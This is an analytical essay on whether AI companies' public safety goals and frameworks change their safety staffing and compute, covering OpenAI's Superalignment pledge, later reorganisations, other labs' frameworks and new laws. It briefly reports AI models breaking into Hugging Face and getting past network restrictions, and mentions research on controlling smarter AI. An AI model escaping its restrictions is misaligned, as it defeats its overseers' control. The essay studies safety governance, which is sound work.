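The halt of 7 August is the only one that a company attributed mainly to a capability threshold. OpenAI's managers had just dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face and might have read the same test results more leniently a month earlier. But an incident gives a company a reason to fix whatever failed, whereas the threshold led OpenAI to restrict Astra, a different model that hadn't broken into anything, because of what it might be able to do. This supports the view that launch requirements shift resources, at least once a company believes the danger is real.

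There is better evidence that public goals affect the direction of work than that they affect staffing. Anthropic reached some difficult goals without a threat of delay, and one of them revived work that an impossible requirement had stalled. But none of the goals has yet visibly brought in product engineers on the scale of the August transfer. Sceptics can say they predicted this, since they expect spending to rise when leaders are worried, as they are after a break-in.

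Karnofsky thinks public goals get their force from common knowledge, and incidents may create pressure partly in the same way. When a break-in makes the news, everyone in the company knows that their colleagues have heard about it. Nobody has to argue about whether a model has crossed a written threshold, and an engineer who asks for help with isolation doesn't need to explain why it matters.

They are a poor substitute for a framework because the damage comes first and the repairs tend to address only the last failure. Two months after the Hugging Face incident, another OpenAI model got past its network restrictions. Some dangers are too serious for a company to wait for damage before acting. Anthropic built its biological weapons filters before any attack with Claude forced it to, and the deadline in the RSP is still the best available explanation for their timing.

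## Whether the pressure works at other companies

Karnofsky thinks a safety framework gets most of its effect from employees who take it seriously. In 2023 OpenAI had a team of such people, led by one of the company's founders, and publicly promised them a huge amount of computing power. People familiar with the team say it never received most of that computing power.

### The Superalignment pledge

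OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They hoped to build an AI system roughly as good at safety research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do much of the work. They also planned to deliberately train some models to misbehave, to test whether their methods could detect it. The team therefore needed chips at least as much as staff.

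OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The words "to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by that July, however much it bought later. OpenAI attached no consequence to missing the pledge, so it could still train and sell its models if the Superalignment team got less.

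*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the Superalignment team never came close to getting that share, based on conversations with six people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more in between. Superalignment asked repeatedly, and senior managers routinely refused. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

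Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 article in The New Yorker. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

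One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%, and suggested three possible readings. The table shows how much they differ, assuming OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and had three times as much a year later. The threefold increase is an invented figure.

| Reading of the pledge | Compute for safety in the first year | Share of the company's compute a year later |
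|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20 units | 6.7% |
| 5% in each of the four years | 5 units | 1.7% |
| 1–2% a year for three years, and the rest in the fourth | 1–2 units | 0.3–0.7% |

On the second reading, a team with 1–2% of the company's compute might have been getting roughly what OpenAI had promised. On the third, nobody could show before the fourth year that OpenAI had broken its promise. OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on the problem, not for this team alone, and had said it expected many teams to contribute. But Murati's reported answer makes these readings hard to use as a defence, because she would have had no reason to call the pledge unrealistic if OpenAI was on course to meet it.

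Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. In posts quoted by Fortune (2024), he also told employees he believed they could change the company's culture.

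OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other jobs. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. The team had lost the argument about priorities as well as the one about chips, because both men preferred testing models in development to theoretical work on controlling future ones.

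This complicates Karnofsky's claim. Superalignment's members took the danger seriously, but they didn't control the budget. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win compute for the team. He voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never came back to work after Altman returned. Five sources said the team's problems got worse after this, though another said the problems had existed from the start. Committed employees may be necessary for a framework to work, but they also need the support of at least one senior person, and preferably more.

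### Why nobody had to deliver the compute

Giving chips to Superalignment could slow down OpenAI's next model, while refusing the team's requests didn't delay any product. The product teams therefore had no reason to help Leike get chips, and they obviously had reason to want those chips for themselves.

The New Yorker estimated that the promised compute was potentially worth more than $1 billion. If it was worth $1 billion and the team received a tenth of it, OpenAI kept $900 million worth of computing for other uses. The invented company in the staffing example needed only $2.5 million to keep its public goal. Embarrassment that would persuade executives to spend $2.5 million may do little to persuade them to give up $900 million worth of computing. Most of OpenAI's embarrassment also came after the team had gone.

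OpenAI could have tied the promise to its own plans, for example by committing not to start a large training run until Superalignment had received its full share of compute for the previous quarter. The staff preparing the next run would then have asked whether Leike's team was getting its compute. They would also have insisted on a clear way to calculate the 20%, because they would have needed to know whether they could start.

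Under such a rule, twenty-five researchers may be unable to use a fifth of a company's chips productively, and the company can meet the quota with its worst hardware. A launch requirement usually avoids these problems by specifying a result, such as filters that expert attackers can't beat. But in 2023 nobody knew what result would prove that people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. For research this open-ended, a promise of resources may be the best a company can offer, which makes it more important to say how much, by when and on which chips.

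Supporters of public goals can reasonably say that this one was bad. It was ambitious but achievable only if OpenAI was willing to pay for it, and Murati's remark suggests the company wasn't. Unlike Anthropic with its Roadmap, OpenAI also didn't grade its progress in public. The sceptics' simpler explanation is that OpenAI got most of the benefit by making the promise. Leike told The New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

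The pledge wasn't part of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023. That framework held back Astra in 2026 because its rule applied directly to the product. The contrast between the pledge and the framework is some of the better evidence for launch requirements, because both come from a single company. The comparison isn't clean, though, because several of the executives had changed by then and the break-in at Hugging Face had made the danger much easier to believe in.

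### OpenAI's safety teams after Superalignment

OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division, and has continued to integrate safety work this way. Soon after the resignations, Holmes suggested in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the change might have advantages over a separate team, though he accepted that critics had good reason to doubt whether safety would get enough priority. A researcher who works beside the people training a model can hear about a problem months before a separate team would, but she may also find it harder to object when her own manager wants the model finished.

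OpenAI's preparedness work, which covers catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyber attacks, has changed leaders more than once. Fortune (2025) reported that the company moved an earlier head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to a job on AI reasoning in 2024, with safety as a related part of the role. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head at a salary of around $550,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that the company filled the post in February 2026 with Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic. Altman said that extremely powerful models were coming and would need strong safeguards.

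An expensive appointment shows that a company is willing to pay for one person, but not how many people report to him, how much compute they get or whether he can stop a launch. OpenAI hasn't published a budget or headcount for its preparedness work that would answer the first two questions.

OpenAI reorganised again in July 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relays a Wired report that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would become interim head. Heidecke had taken over in 2024, when Lilian Weng left. Jain would report to Mia Glaese, whose new job covered both research and safety. In a memo to staff, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them closer together, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. He wanted safety staff to be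 involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, OpenAI still had a head of preparedness at that point. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI then disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies. Either way, nobody appears to have lost a job. But Constantin points out that, on the newspaper's account, no single team now sees all the risks together. OpenAI did not explain in its statement how this affected Scandinaro.

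In the autumn, OpenAI both gained and lost people who worked on safety. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* reports that in September the company appointed Paul Christiano to the board of its nonprofit foundation and to the Safety and Security Committee, which can approve or refuse the release of a model. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers and is well known for his work on AI risk. Around the end of the month, David Robinson, who led the team responsible for transparency about safety, resigned. Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of other outlets' reporting, also reports that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly leaking confidential information.

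OpenAI probably spends more on safety than it did in 2024, given the monitoring it introduced in August, though none of this shows whether it does. Even so, the repeated reorganisations make safety work harder. A safety lead who wants engineers from another department needs to know its managers and have some of their trust, and each successor has to build those relationships again.

### Who owns the framework at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

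Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under the February 2025 version, when a model reaches an alert threshold, staff write a response plan and one or more of the company's governance bodies review it. These bodies include DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A plan can pause development or release if the available safeguards aren't good enough.

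Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. If Meta judges that a model poses a critical risk it can't reduce, the company says it will stop development. If the risk is high but not critical, Meta says it will hold back the release while it adds safeguards. Meta leaves the final judgement to "senior-level decision-makers", and no single safety officer is responsible for the whole framework.

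xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a draft in February 2025 and planned to replace it within three months. The final version came out in August, about three months late. xAI said it planned to assign a "risk owner" to each major danger, such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. It also said it might temporarily shut down a system if that was the only way to deal with an emergency.

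| Company | Who owns the framework | Who can delay a launch | Public evidence of a change in staff or spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Several internal councils | The councils, when they review a response plan | Growth figures for one safety team in 2023 and 2024 |
| Meta | Senior leaders | The same leaders | No figure in the framework |
| xAI | Planned owners for each risk | No named person | No figure in the framework; press reports of a very small team |

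In an August 2024 post, Rohin Shah and colleagues, who lead much of DeepMind's research on catastrophic risk, wrote that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. DeepMind published its framework partway through the second period. The team may have grown slightly faster in 2024, since it added nearly as large a percentage in less than eight months, but it was already growing quickly before the framework existed. It also does a lot of research that the framework doesn't call for. These are among the best staffing figures any developer has published, but they don't establish that the framework had an effect.

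xAI comes closest to the kind of company Karnofsky has in mind when he says a policy achieves little without committed staff. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that only two or three people had worked on AI safety there for most of 2025. If so, a separate owner for each major risk would have used up the entire team. Filters for biological and chemical requests were running on Grok 4 that summer, so a few people can evidently get a safeguard into a product. They would have much more trouble testing it thoroughly, repairing it when someone got past it, and preparing for the next model at the same time.

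The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade AI companies. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta and xAI were in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI more intelligent than people. The ranking fits Karnofsky's claim, because the companies with the best-known safety teams got the highest grades.

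It is weak support, however, because the experts rely mainly on public documents and on the companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a company can improve its grade by disclosing more without hiring anyone. The index also doesn't report each company's budget for safeguards. Asking companies how many full-time staff worked on their framework's safeguards this year and last year would be more useful here than another grade, even if some declined to answer.

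### Conditions inside a company

Early in OpenAI's history, employees changed a decision without any formal power. According to The New Yorker, executives discussed getting governments to bid against each other for access to the company's technology, but dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, who worked there at the time, thought Altman cared more about the risk of losing staff than about the risk of conflict between great powers. Brockman says the idea was never serious. If Hedley is right, committed staff influence a company partly because they are hard to replace. They lose that leverage once they quit, though, so the people who left in 2024 gave up whatever influence they had.

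Support from executives seems to matter most when it takes up their time. Amodei spent a noticeable part of three months drafting the first RSP, so he had a personal stake in how it turned out. Sutskever gave Superalignment a similar advantage until he fell out with Altman. A framework that depends on one executive can lose its budget because of a quarrel unrelated to safety. Requiring the board to review safety staffing every quarter would make this less likely, since a new executive would have to explain any cut.

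An officer also has to be able to influence every department, and sometimes other companies, because a requirement creates no pressure if a partner can launch without meeting it and face no consequences. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated the jailbreak filters across product teams and cloud partners. OpenAI also had a launch requirement, but The New Yorker reports that its partner Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing the required safety review. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the breach was "completely ignored".

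Being told about a plan gives safety staff much less power than having the authority to reject it. When Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture, he told staff that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike asked him not to suggest falsely that they had approved it. An officer who sees every plan but can't reject any of them may end up lending credibility to decisions she disagrees with.

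The evidence for having a separate team check other people's work is more mixed. Anthropic had such a team check its tests of Claude 3 Opus. Few people like looking for faults in a test their own team has just finished, so a separate team is probably better at finding them. But OpenAI held back Astra only weeks after merging its safety and research teams, which suggests that a company can act on bad news without a separate team. The merger may matter more when a result is ambiguous and research managers and safety staff interpret it differently.

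The evidence for protected reporting is stronger. Altman didn't mention the release in India during hours of briefing, and OpenAI's board learned of it from an employee who took a board member aside after a meeting. The press didn't report Superalignment's shortage of compute for most of the team's existence. Even in May 2024, Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously, some of them because they feared losing their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back equity from former employees who criticised it or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was removing it.

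If those employees had been free to speak in the autumn of 2023, OpenAI would have faced the embarrassment while it could still provide the chips. A public goal can put pressure on the executives who set the budget only if other people know when it is failing.

Outsiders can help if they see how a company works in practice and can report what they find. METR's access to Anthropic's private figures led to a useful disagreement about the automated-research threshold. By contrast, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker article, the inquiry into Altman's dismissal produced no written report, so other employees and later board members had little to learn from. Christiano's committee at OpenAI has more power than a reviewer because it can refuse a release. Its effect on hiring will depend on whether managers expect it to use that power. One well-publicised refusal over a missing safeguard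 might increase the next year's safety budget more than several years of approvals would.

### Legal duties to follow a framework and to fund it

Legislators have mostly required companies to publish frameworks and follow them, rather than to give the people who carry them out enough resources. The clearest attempt to require enough resources is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

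In the code's safety and security chapter, companies agree to assign clear responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking serious risks. Measure 8.2 requires their management bodies to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible, including staff, money, access to information and computing power. A safety lead in Leike's position could cite this measure when asking for chips, and the company would have to consider whether it could defend its decision to the EU's AI Office if it refused.

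"Appropriate" is open to interpretation. The code sets no minimum headcount or share of compute, so a company can say that its small team is big enough for its risks. The measure is also limited to the risks of a company's own models. Superalignment was working mostly on AI that didn't exist yet, so OpenAI could have argued that the measure didn't cover much of the team's research.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the resourcing measure, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act if it offers its most capable models in Europe, but it hasn't accepted the measure's wording. So the measure depends partly on companies' willingness to accept it.

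California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. They must describe the internal governance that ensures they carry it out, but they can choose what that governance is. A company could comply by naming one overworked officer, as long as it described her role accurately. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to change a framework quietly, although the reasons don't have to persuade anyone.

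The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than half the cost of the ten extra engineers in the staffing example, so a company that thought only about the fine might prefer to pay it. Executives may worry more about the state's power to penalise false statements about whether a company is following its framework, and about the bad publicity a lawsuit from the attorney general would bring.

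SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report to their officers and directors at least every quarter.

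These protections would help someone in the position of the employee who reported the release in India, if her job was covered. They would do less for a researcher whose team keeps losing its chips, because a tight budget is not a specific danger and usually doesn't break the law. Falling short of a promised amount would break the law if the company had put that amount in its framework, since SB 53 requires it to follow what it wrote. OpenAI made its 20% pledge in a blog post, but in a framework today the pledge would be legally binding for as long as it stayed there.

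New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Developers will need some staff on duty to recognise incidents and report them in time, but the deadline doesn't require them to hire engineers who might prevent incidents.

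Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, which SB 53 does not. How much an audit helps with staffing and budgets depends on what the company has promised. An auditor can confirm that a senior officer signed off on every release without learning whether she had any staff. But if the framework promises 40 full-time security engineers, the auditor can count them, so audits make specific promises more valuable.

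Amodei describes all three state laws as transparency legislation and now thinks they don't go far enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that qualified third parties test powerful models for four kinds of risk, and that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The proposal includes strong security standards but no minimum budget for meeting them.

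A legally required safeguard test might direct more money to safety work than a vague duty to provide appropriate resources. A safety team could tell executives that a missing safeguard would keep the product off the market, and the executives couldn't remove the requirement by amending company policy. They could still lobby for an easier test, and a regulator with too few experts might accept a weak safeguard. But a product manager who expected a serious inspection in June would have a good reason to lend engineers to the safety team in January.
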